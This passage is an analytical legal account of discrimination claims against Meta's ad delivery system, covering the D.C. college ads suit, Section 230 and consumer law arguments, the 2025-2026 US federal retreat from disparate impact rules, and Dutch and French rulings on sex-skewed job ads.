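The reason for the different treatment is less clear. Users may know one college's name better than the other's, or have relatives who went there. The researchers acknowledge this problem and tried to limit it by choosing colleges that were neither elite nor near the people who saw the ads. Meta could still argue that Strayer interests more Black users than Colorado State does. The audit cannot rule that out or show whether the software used race or only behaviour that correlates with race.

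The real ads also make it harder to assign responsibility. For American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the gap grew from 2 or 3 points to 12 or 13 when the ads included faces. The colleges chose those pictures and Meta's system responded to them, so both contributed to the skew. The neutral ads isolate Meta's part better, but they look less like the ads students usually see.

The audit is reliable only for the difference in the share of Black viewers between paired ads. In additional tests with voters from Florida and North Carolina, a for-profit college's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black in one run and 70% Black when the researchers swapped the states. The audit therefore cannot establish what share of the audience would have been Black under a fair system. It also covered only nine colleges, used small budgets, and included no audience in the District of Columbia.

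### The complaint

The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) cites all three rounds of the audit, much of the earlier research on Facebook's delivery of job and credit ads, and the Justice Department's tests with housing ads. Another study, from 2022, changed only the person pictured in an ad and found that ads showing Black people went more often to Black users. The Center also quotes Meta's 2023 paper on VRS, in which Meta acknowledged that wrong predictions can skew delivery.

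The Center's lawyers also described how Meta could know or infer a user's race. Their examples include photos, friends, membership of groups such as "Black Girls RUN! Washington, D.C.", and the "African American" category that Facebook once offered advertisers. They also allege that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. These facts make it plausible that the delivery system uses race or a close substitute, but they don't show that it does.

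The Center claims three injuries to Black users in the District: they miss information about public colleges, receive ads for for-profit colleges instead, and suffer the stigma of being treated as less able students. To show why the second injury matters, its lawyers describe high fees, heavy debts and low graduation rates at for-profit colleges, and nearly 24,000 fraud complaints that students filed against such colleges between the start of 2017 and March 2019.

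The Center offers little evidence about actual users in the District. It has decades of experience testing businesses for discrimination, including taxis that pass by Black customers, but it reports no test of Meta's ads and names no one who missed an ad for a public college. The claim that Meta "denies" Black users this information is also stronger than the audit's figures support. In one neutral test, Strayer's audience was 54.0% Black and Colorado State's was 46.6% Black. If each ad had reached the same number of people, Colorado State's would have reached about 14% fewer Black users than Strayer's, but still many.

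### Social media as a public accommodation

Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). She did not mention the audit in the order, but it mattered at this stage because it gave the Equal Rights Center's lawyers something specific to allege.

The case rests on the D.C. Human Rights Act, which guarantees "full and equal enjoyment" of the services of any place of public accommodation. The Act defines such a place as any person or place that gives someone in the District access to a service or a good, even if it charges nothing and has no premises there. Facebook and Instagram easily meet this definition, and the order records no argument from Meta that they don't.

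Ads are less obviously a service to the people who see them, because advertisers pay for them and many users would gladly do without them. The Center answers that users give Meta their data in exchange for a package that includes personalised ads, which tell them about opportunities they might never have looked for. Meta's promise to make ads "as interesting and useful to you as possible" supports this argument. Williams found that the Center had made an "archetypal allegation" of unequal service.

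On this theory, Meta's duty comes from serving the public, so the Center does not have to show that Meta is a college, an employer or a landlord. *Liapes* used California's Unruh Act in a similar way, but that Act generally requires intentional discrimination. The D.C. law also forbids any practice with the "effect or consequence" of violating it, which gives the Center a disparate impact claim.

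### Meta's arguments and the judge's answers

| Meta's argument | Williams's answer |
|---|---|
| The Center had not identified consumers who could sue, and its class was too broad | Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District are a sufficient class, and D.C. courts have let groups sue for the general public |
| The Human Rights Act's rule on discriminatory ads applies, not its general rule on equal service | The rule on ads covers ads which indicate that a business will refuse to serve someone, and the Center alleges nothing of the kind |
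| The Center had not adequately alleged intent or an unjustified disparate impact | The Center named a practice, the delivery algorithm, and connected it to a racial disparity |
| The Center had identified no misstatement, and nothing Meta said was misleading | The Center identified several statements, and the law does not require that anyone was misled |
| Section 230 protects Meta because advertisers supplied the ads | The alleged harm comes from Meta's steering, not from the content of the ads |

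Meta objected that there were "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received the ads, let alone enrolled and been harmed as a result. The D.C. Superior Court treated this as a question about the merits rather than standing. The Center will find the objection harder to avoid later, when it has to prove what happened to users in the District.

The second answer bears on the argument by Datta and colleagues that choosing an audience can itself "indicate" a preference, which was the weakest step in their case under housing law. The Center did not need this argument because it sued under the rule on equal service. Williams's reading of the D.C. rule on ads does not support the argument, although that rule is narrower than the Fair Housing Act's ban on indicating a preference.

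Williams said little about disparate treatment. The Center alleged that Meta chose users partly because of their race or proxies for it, and the judge accepted that as enough for a claim under the equal service rule. But the detailed reasoning covers only disparate impact, and the judge did not explain when using an algorithm would count as intentional discrimination if nobody had set it to use race. The judge also left open whether Meta could justify a disparity. Meta had argued that the alleged impact was not "unjustified", but the judge addressed only causation.

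### A different way around Section 230

In *Vargas* and *Liapes*, the courts asked whether Facebook had materially contributed to the unlawful content. Williams instead asked where the alleged harm came from. Judge Neal Kravitz of the same court had taken this approach in the District's suit over harm to children on Meta's platforms, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Section 230 Claim Fails in Bid to Escape Kids Harm Case* (2024) reports. Kravitz read Section 230 to protect a platform only from claims over harm that arises from particular content supplied by others.

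The difference helps a plaintiff who has no complaint about an ad's words or pictures. Under the material contribution test, the Center would have to argue that the audience is part of the ad's content and that Meta helped create it. Kravitz's approach makes that argument unnecessary because it treats steering as Meta's own conduct.

The argument's weak point is that some of the claimed harm does depend on the ads. Being steered to a college ad does more harm if the college is expensive and of poor quality. In a footnote, Williams agreed with Kravitz that Section 230 does not protect a platform merely because the harm would not have happened without someone else's content. Otherwise the statute would cover almost anything a platform did with an ad.

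Meta takes the opposite view of what a publisher does. In another consumer suit in the same court over scam ads, Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes decisions about how to "monitor, moderate, or disseminate third-party content" as the core of publishing. It cites federal appeals rulings such as *Force v. Facebook* (2019), which protected Facebook's algorithms for suggesting content. When Williams ruled, neither the U.S. Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided the question.

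The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026) strengthens the Center's position, though it does not bind courts in the District. The court held unanimously that Section 230 does not bar claims over harm from Meta's own conduct, in that case claims that Meta designed Instagram to exploit children's vulnerabilities and misled consumers about its safety. A commentary, *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), objects that the court interpreted the 1996 statute from scratch, although judges had decided over a thousand cases on it.

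### Two uses of consumer protection law

The Center brought both of its claims under the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices and lets public interest organisations sue on consumers' behalf. The first claim relies on the rule that a business can violate this Act by violating the Human Rights Act in its dealings with consumers. To win that claim, the Center still has to prove discrimination under the Human Rights Act.

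The second claim, deception, has a test of its own. The Center alleges that Meta misled Black users in three ways:

- It told them its system gave them the most relevant and valuable ads, when it selected college ads partly by race.
- It described the system as a personalised service of a certain quality, when it relied on generalisations about race.
- It did not disclose that race played a part, a fact that could affect whether people trust the ads or share their data.

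The last allegation concerns what Meta did not disclose. D.C. law has a separate provision on failing to state a material fact, but the Center relied on the provision on misrepresenting one. Williams accepted the claim under that provision.

The Center does not have to prove for these claims that Meta intended to mislead anyone, or that any user was deceived or harmed. A week after Williams's order, the District's highest court made such claims easier to prove in a separate case about Facebook users' data. According to Bloomberg Law's *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal* (2025), the court held that a plaintiff alleging unintentional misrepresentation needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence). The trial court had required clear and convincing evidence.

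Section 230 is also a weak defense against deception claims, because a company's statements about its own product are not information from someone else. Kravitz had already held that claims about Meta's omissions did not treat it as a publisher. In the scam ads case, Meta replies that a claim's label doesn't matter if the underlying complaint is about other people's ads.

The deception claim is harder to prove than the disparate impact claim in one respect, because a disparate impact claim can succeed even if the algorithm never uses race. If Meta's software selects users only by their browsing and clicks, the company can say that its statements about relevance were true. The Center would have to argue that "relevant" is misleading for a system that relies on group patterns. The audit is much stronger evidence of unequal results than of a hidden use of race.

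Meta had also argued that its statements could not mislead anyone as a matter of law. Williams replied that no consumer need actually be misled, but that does not answer the argument, because the provision on misrepresentation still requires a tendency to mislead. Meta can raise the argument again with evidence about what it told users.

### Railway passengers and average users

David Brody formerly led the team at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law that investigated and developed the case. In the Brookings Institution essay *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) argues that the Center's approach revives an old one. The Interstate Commerce Act barred railways from giving anyone an "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage", and civil rights lawyers used it against segregation on trains and buses long before the Civil Rights Act of 1964.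 In *Mitchell v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Act prohibited racial segregation in railway carriages.

Brody finds a precedent for the claim about silence in two decisions of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In 1968 the commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because those landlords knew they were following a definite rule, whereas Meta's engineers may not know which patterns in the data lead to a racial skew.

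Brody argues that consumer law gives states another way to act against discriminatory algorithms while the federal government withdraws from civil rights enforcement and some courts may narrow disparate impact liability. The usual legal test for an unfair practice differs from the test for discrimination, but the unfairness claim in this case borrows its test from the Human Rights Act, so only the deception claim is independent of discrimination law.

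In the most ambitious part of the essay, Brody concludes that a platform cannot justify steering by race on the ground that fewer people in the excluded group are interested. Brody reasons from the railways, which had argued that few Black passengers wanted the better carriages or a meal in the dining car. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court replied that it was no answer to a passenger refused service that "on the average, persons like him are served".

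Suppose, for example, that a platform has one free slot per user and no information about its users except their race. Among Black users, 3% would click on a for-profit college's ad and 2% on a public college's ad, while for white users the figures are reversed. If the colleges bid the same amount per click, every Black user sees the for-profit ad and every white user sees the public one. The Black users who would have clicked on the public college's ad never see it, although there are two of them for every three who would have clicked on the for-profit ad.

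That platform would be treating people according to their race, and the railway cases are good authority against its excuse. Meta's system is more complicated because it uses both a person's own behaviour and the behaviour of people with similar profiles, according to the research that Imana and colleagues cite. If it shows Strayer's ad to a woman who has been reading Strayer's page, it is responding to her own behaviour. If it shows the ad to a student who has never looked at a college, because people with similar profiles clicked on it, the student is in much the same position as the railway passenger.

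The railway cases also involved passengers who had asked for a service and faced an explicit racial rule. A Facebook user has not asked for a particular ad, and showing one ad means leaving out another. A platform has to predict interest, and all predictions about people use information about other people. The cases therefore support Brody's conclusion where a platform selects ads by race or a deliberate substitute for it. They don't settle whether a platform may defend a disparate impact by showing that its predictions were accurate.

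Even then, Meta would have to show that its predictions deserve that much weight. For-profit colleges have targeted some people for years, giving them more chances to click on the colleges' ads, so their clicks partly reflect earlier marketing. Predictions can also be wrong. The Center cites a Muslim organisation's summer internship ad, which Facebook delivered to an audience that was 73% male, although far more women than men apply for the internship.

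### Did Meta alone choose the audience?

In the second scenario of Datta and colleagues, an advertiser asks to reach everyone and the platform's software divides the audience on its own. The audit's neutral ads come close to this scenario, because the researchers targeted equal numbers of Black and white voters, used plain pictures and left the rest to Meta. Datta and colleagues thought that a platform in this scenario would lose Section 230 protection, and Williams reached the same conclusion by a different argument.

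Real college ads match the scenario less closely than the audit's neutral ads do, because a college may target particular groups, upload a list of past applicants or choose pictures that influence delivery. Its earlier campaigns may also have shaped the data Meta's system learned from. Meta could therefore argue that colleges partly determined which ads users in the District saw. To answer that argument, the Center would need Meta's records of how colleges targeted their ads and who received them.

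### Where the case stands

The Equal Rights Center has not proved its allegations at trial. Williams ordered Meta to file its answer by August 14, 2025, and both sides to propose a schedule by September 2. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the plaintiff, still describes the claims as allegations on its campaign page, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*. No trial, settlement or further ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

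A dispute about where users may sue could end the case first. The D.C. consumer law lets an organisation sue on behalf of consumers only if those consumers could bring the suit "in their own right". In its June 2026 motion in the scam ads case, Meta argued that Facebook users cannot sue in the District because its terms of service require them to bring disputes in California courts. D.C. trial judges have dismissed suits against hotel and car rental companies for this reason. Appeals in two of those cases, against Hilton and Avis, were pending when Meta filed its motion.

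Williams's order records no such argument from Meta in the Center's case. But the District's highest court treats this kind of standing as a limit on a court's power to hear a case, so Meta may be able to raise the argument later. If the companies win those appeals, a judge could dismiss the Center's suit without deciding whether Meta's delivery of college ads discriminates.

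## The US government's retreat from disparate impact rules

The Equal Rights Center can challenge the effects of Meta's ad delivery because District of Columbia law covers unjustified effects as well as intent. This matters to anyone relying on an audit, which measures who saw an ad but rarely shows why. Federal housing and employment laws also allow disparate impact claims, which require no proof of intent. But since April 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing these claims, and several have removed or proposed to remove the regulations that set them out.

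### The three-step test

In a disparate impact case, the burden of proof shifts between the two sides. Title VII's version has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, summarises:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
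2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Housing cases follow the same order, but the defendant has to show a valid interest of its own instead of a connection to a job.

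Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to every adult in a city. Half of the eligible users are Black, but the platform delivers the ad to an audience that is 35% Black. A Black woman looking for a flat sues the platform.

A plaintiff first has to identify the practice that caused the gap in who saw the ad. The platform will attribute the gap to rival advertisers' bids, the landlord's choice of picture and users' past clicks. A paired-ad audit would help the plaintiff trace at least part of the gap to the platform. The plaintiff could also name the auction rules as the practice, since the platform wrote them.

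The platform will then say that it predicts clicks to show people relevant ads and get landlords more replies for their money. A court would probably accept that as a valid interest. It is less clear that predicted clicks deserve so much weight in housing ads, because the landlord wants a tenant and a click is only a rough sign that someone will become one.

The plaintiff's best candidate for a less discriminatory alternative is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), but the platform would object to the cost. Imana and colleagues measured a 12% increase in the cost of reaching each person, so a budget that reaches 100,000 people without VRS would reach about 89,000 with it. The claim could depend on whether the court considers VRS equally effective despite the smaller reach.

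### Inclusive Communities and robust causation

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas group had accused the state of granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

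The Court also limited these claims. It warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough for liability, because defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. A plaintiff must therefore meet a "robust causality requirement" by connecting the disparity to the defendant's own policy. Justice Kennedy wrote that the Dallas group's claim should fail if, for example, federal law had left the state little discretion over the credits.

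An ad platform has plenty of discretion, because it designs the auction and trains the models that predict clicks. But if the skew comes from other companies' bids, the platform can argue that the suit would hold it liable for "racial disparities [it] did not create", which the causation requirement is meant to prevent.

Employment law has a similar rule. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were non-white and most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers also had to identify a specific practice that caused the difference. The Ad Library figures in the truckers' charge against Meta have the same weakness, because they show a difference but not which practice caused it.

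### The changes from April 2025 to July 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order set a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its practical effect depended on what each agency did next.

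The EEOC stopped investigating charges based solely on disparate impact on September 30, 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. This policy does not cover charges that also allege intentional discrimination, and the Facebook help page cited in the truckers' charge is some evidence of that. Workers can also sue over disparate impact without the agency's support, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes.

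In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The department did not invite public comment. It relied on an exception for rules about matters such as grants and contracts, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The change has little direct effect on ad platforms, but it matters a great deal for federally funded colleges and housing agencies that advertise on them. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so enforcement already depended on the government.

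On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations. It had adopted them in 2013 and rewritten them in 2020 to reflect *Inclusive Communities*. A federal court blocked the 2020 version before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023. HUD (2026) cited the executive order and *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court's ruling against deference to agencies. HUD reasoned that its regulations add little if courts decide what the Fair Housing Act means.

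The same reasoning implies that deleting the regulations would change little in court. HUD wrote that the proposal would not "affect any rights or obligations", and Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advised housing companies to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. But courts would lose the written test of who has to prove what, as Lehman notes. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the reinstated regulations still stand.

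HUD's 2024 guidance on digital advertising applied the Fair Housing Act to ad targeting and ad delivery. HUD has since revoked some guidance documents that it considered inconsistent with the Act, and has given priority to claims of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026)). It is unclear whether the advertising guidance was one of the documents revoked. Even if it still stands, courts never had to follow it, and HUD's new priorities make the agency unlikely to act over an unintended skew in who sees an ad.

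The CFPB went further than HUD, which had proposed to leave disparate impact to the courts. The CFPB's April 2026 rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Regulation B had recognised them since 1977 as the "effects test". That test was based on congressional committee reports, and the bureau argues that the Act itself lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

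The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule on May 27, 2026. The plaintiffs include a business that helps lenders find bias in their credit models, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) reports. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect in July, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the justices may well agree with the bureau.

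The Education Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on July 23, 2026, effective immediately and without public comment. The standard had mainly affected school discipline, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The change does not affect the Equal Rights Center's case over college ads, which was brought under local law against Meta, not the colleges.

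### A harder test for job discrimination

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel gave the EEOC the opinion that contains the summary of Title VII's three steps. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional and that Title VII covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Each step would become harder for a plaintiff:

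| Step | What the opinion requires | Likely result for ad delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The plaintiff must allege specific facts from the start that tie the disparity to one practice | Audience figures alone would fail, but a paired-ad audit might be enough |
| Justification | The practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose | Predicting clicks would almost certainly pass |
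| Alternative | The plaintiff must prove that another practice works just as well, counting its cost | The extra cost of VRS might rule it out |

The Office of Legal Counsel also argues in the opinion that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter a racial balance. VRS does not receive any user's race, but one of its purposes is to bring the racial make-up of an ad's audience closer to a target. By this reasoning, VRS, the remedy that the Justice Department negotiated with Meta in 2022, could be intentional discrimination against users who see fewer housing ads because of it.

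The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact under Title VII. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found that it did not intend to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was still serious, since the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race. The office relies more heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act applies only when the facts support a strong inference of intent. *Callais* shows that the present Court may be willing to narrow other civil rights laws, but the Court did not interpret Title VII in that case, and Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include the disparate impact test.

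The National Women's Law Center (2026) objects that the opinion would make discrimination harder to prove than under the standards courts now apply. Judges do not have to follow the opinion. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas expects the commission to address the issues in a later proposal, according to Seyfarth.

### What agencies cannot change

Agencies can rewrite their regulations, withdraw guidance and decide which cases to bring. They cannot amend a statute, overrule a court or stop a private plaintiff from suing. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) makes this point about the June opinion, which left private and state claims in place. The effect of the retreat therefore differs from one law to another:

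| Law | Federal action | Can a private plaintiff still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | HUD proposed to delete its regulations | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Title VII | The EEOC stopped investigating charges based only on disparate impact | Yes, under *Griggs* and the 1991 amendment |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB declared that the statute does not allow such claims | Unsettled, because the Supreme Court has never decided |
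| Title VI | The Justice and Education Departments removed the standard from their regulations | No, since *Sandoval* |
| State civil rights laws | None of these changes amends them | Yes, where the state's law allows it |

Disparate treatment claims also remain, and statistics can support them. The Justice Department's Title VI rule suggests that the government will look for intentional discrimination where outcomes differ by race, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*. An audit could therefore still matter in a federal case, but only as evidence of intent. In any new housing case against Meta, the government could allege disparate treatment but is unlikely to repeat the disparate impact claim it made in 2022.

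State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Says Anti-Discrimination Law Covers Algorithmic Discrimination* explains that under the state's anti-discrimination law, a business can be liable for using a discriminatory algorithm that another company developed, even if it did not intend to discriminate. An employer or landlord could face such a claim over an ad that a platform delivered unevenly. The law also covers public accommodations, so a plaintiff might use it against the platform too.

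In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states wrote in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the disparate impact standard remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. The group includes New York as well as California, where both Meta and Google have their headquarters. The attorneys general also encouraged businesses to collect data to check whether their practices are fair. According to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and health care. It creates no new rights or duties, but it notifies companies that these states intend to keep enforcing the standard.

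The federal government can still put financial pressure on state enforcement. In March 2026, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued HUD, alleging that HUD had required state and local fair housing agencies to limit their enforcement of broader local protections in order to receive funding (National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026)). In September, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a "full victory" in the case.

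### Equal opportunity and hidden intent

The administration mainly argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. In the executive order, Trump wrote that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, even if everyone had an equal chance. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that employers respond by making decisions based on race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

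The claim about a presumption is overstated. A plaintiff has to prove causation, and a defendant with a good justification can win. HUD acknowledges in its proposal that its existing regulations allow a practice with a legally sufficient justification. The concern about incentives is stronger, because defending a suit is expensive even for a company that would win. A platform could avoid that expense by adjusting every audience to match a racial target, whether or not its system had treated anyone unfairly. Supporters of disparate impact cannot easily dismiss this concern by saying that a missed ad is a small loss, since their own claims depend on missed ads being a real injury.

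The best reply from supporters of disparate impact rules is that intent is rarely visible in an automated system and may not exist. In April 2024, before the change of policy, several federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that many such systems are "black boxes", sometimes even to their developers. Ad delivery can produce a skew that no engineer intended. If the law required intent, companies would also have less reason to look for such effects.

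The company can learn about the skew from an audit, but knowing about it is not the same as intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts applied that standard to ad delivery, a platform could read an audit, leave its system unchanged because it was profitable, and still deny that it had intended to discriminate.

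## Job ads on Facebook before the Dutch and French equality bodies

In 2025, as US agencies began to retreat from disparate impact, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Meta's delivery of job ads on Facebook discriminated by sex. Both called it *indirect discrimination*, the closest European equivalent of disparate impact. An equality body is a public institution that handles discrimination complaints but usually cannot give orders as a court can. The complaints in both countries relied on audits by Global Witness, a campaign group based in England.

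### Real vacancies and neutral targeting

Global Witness first tried its method in the UK in 2021. It created four ads linked to real vacancies for nursery nurses, pilots, mechanics and psychologists, and asked only that Facebook show them to adults in the UK, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. The group then asked the British equality and data protection regulators to investigate. According to Global Witness, Schona Jolly, the barrister who wrote the submission to the equality regulator, said the facts raised "a strong suspicion" that Facebook was breaking the Equality Act. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

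Between 2022 and 2023 the group ran more ads for real jobs in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. The Dutch and French ads ran over two-day periods, and the audience figures came from Facebook's tool for advertisers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*). The table combines results from Ekklesia, a British think tank, and a statement by the Dutch complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira (*Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*).

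| Where the ads ran | Job | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |
| France | Psychologist | 12% men |
| All six countries | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

An employer's choice of audience cannot explain these figures, because Meta did not let advertisers target job ads by gender in France or the Netherlands. Chance cannot explain them either, because if women were half of the available users, an audience of only 100 people would practically never be 97% female.

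The Dutch ads for receptionists and mechanics allow a comparison similar to a paired-ad audit, although Global Witness did not design them as one. The receptionist ad reached almost only women and the mechanic ad almost only men, so competing advertisers' bids cannot fully explain the difference.

An earlier European test had produced a similar result. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, advertised truck driver jobs on Facebook and reached 4,864 men and 386 women (93% men). AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* also describes a French experiment that varied the ad. One version used a gender-inclusive word for "driver", another used the feminine form, a third showed a country road instead of a truck, and a fourth showed cosmetics. Wording matters in French and Dutch because a job title can indicate a sex. Some of the skew in Global Witness's results could therefore come from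 the ads' wording or pictures rather than from the jobs.

Unlike Imana and colleagues' job audit, these tests did not control for qualifications, so Meta could argue that most trained mechanics are men. That argument would explain the low share of women among people who saw the chef ad only if most chefs in the Netherlands are also men. Global Witness picked jobs with strong stereotypes, so its figures do not show how skewed the audience for an average job ad is.

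### Four complaints

In 2023 Global Witness filed four complaints, one with the human rights body and one with the data protection authority in both the Netherlands and France. Its partners were two women's rights organisations, Bureau Clara Wichmann in the Netherlands and the Fondation des Femmes in France. Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, joined the complaint to the French human rights body.

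The Dutch complaint asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to consider age as well as gender. The evidence on age was more limited, since the main findings concerned men and women. The Institute's finding against Meta was about gender.

### The Dutch decision

On February 18, 2025, the Institute issued Opinion 2025-17, directed at Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe. The Institute had to decide whether Dutch equality law covered a company that was neither the employer nor a recruitment agency. It held that offering job ads on Facebook is a "service" under that law, so the provider may not discriminate by gender, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*.

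The Equal Rights Center's case over college ads in Washington, D.C., rests on a similar idea. The Dutch reasoning may not apply in every EU country, because the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services excludes advertising content and employment. The Institute could rely on Dutch legislation, which goes further than the directive requires.

The Institute agreed that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination, and held that Meta had not refuted it. Meta weakened its case by acknowledging that a user's gender "can be part of the algorithm", a concession recorded in the ruling, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. An American auditor working from outside could only have guessed at gender's role. Meta also did not refute that this information could promote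 stereotyping.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from clicks, so it can build up a biased picture of what a user wants and then reinforce it through the ads it chooses next. The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

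This duty goes much further than the *Feeney* standard of intent, because a platform may breach it just by failing to check for a skew.

The Institute and the Office of Legal Counsel also hold nearly opposite views on correcting for bias. In September 2023 the Institute ruled that Breeze, a dating app, was both allowed and obliged to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination.

### The French decision

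The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*), and that this was indirect discrimination.

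The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job ads non-discriminatory. It gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The recommendation left the choice of measures to Meta and set no numerical target like the variance limits in the US housing settlement, so Meta could change its system and the two sides could still disagree about whether the change was enough.

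### Direct or indirect?

EU law defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU's directives on equal treatment at work and in services use similar definitions. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex, and a defendant generally cannot justify it outside narrow exceptions such as a genuine occupational requirement.

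Lütz (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, gives examples of direct and indirect discrimination in automated hiring. A system discriminates directly if its preset criteria automatically exclude women. Lowering an applicant's score for part-time work or long family leave is indirect discrimination, because those criteria apply to everyone but affect more women than men.

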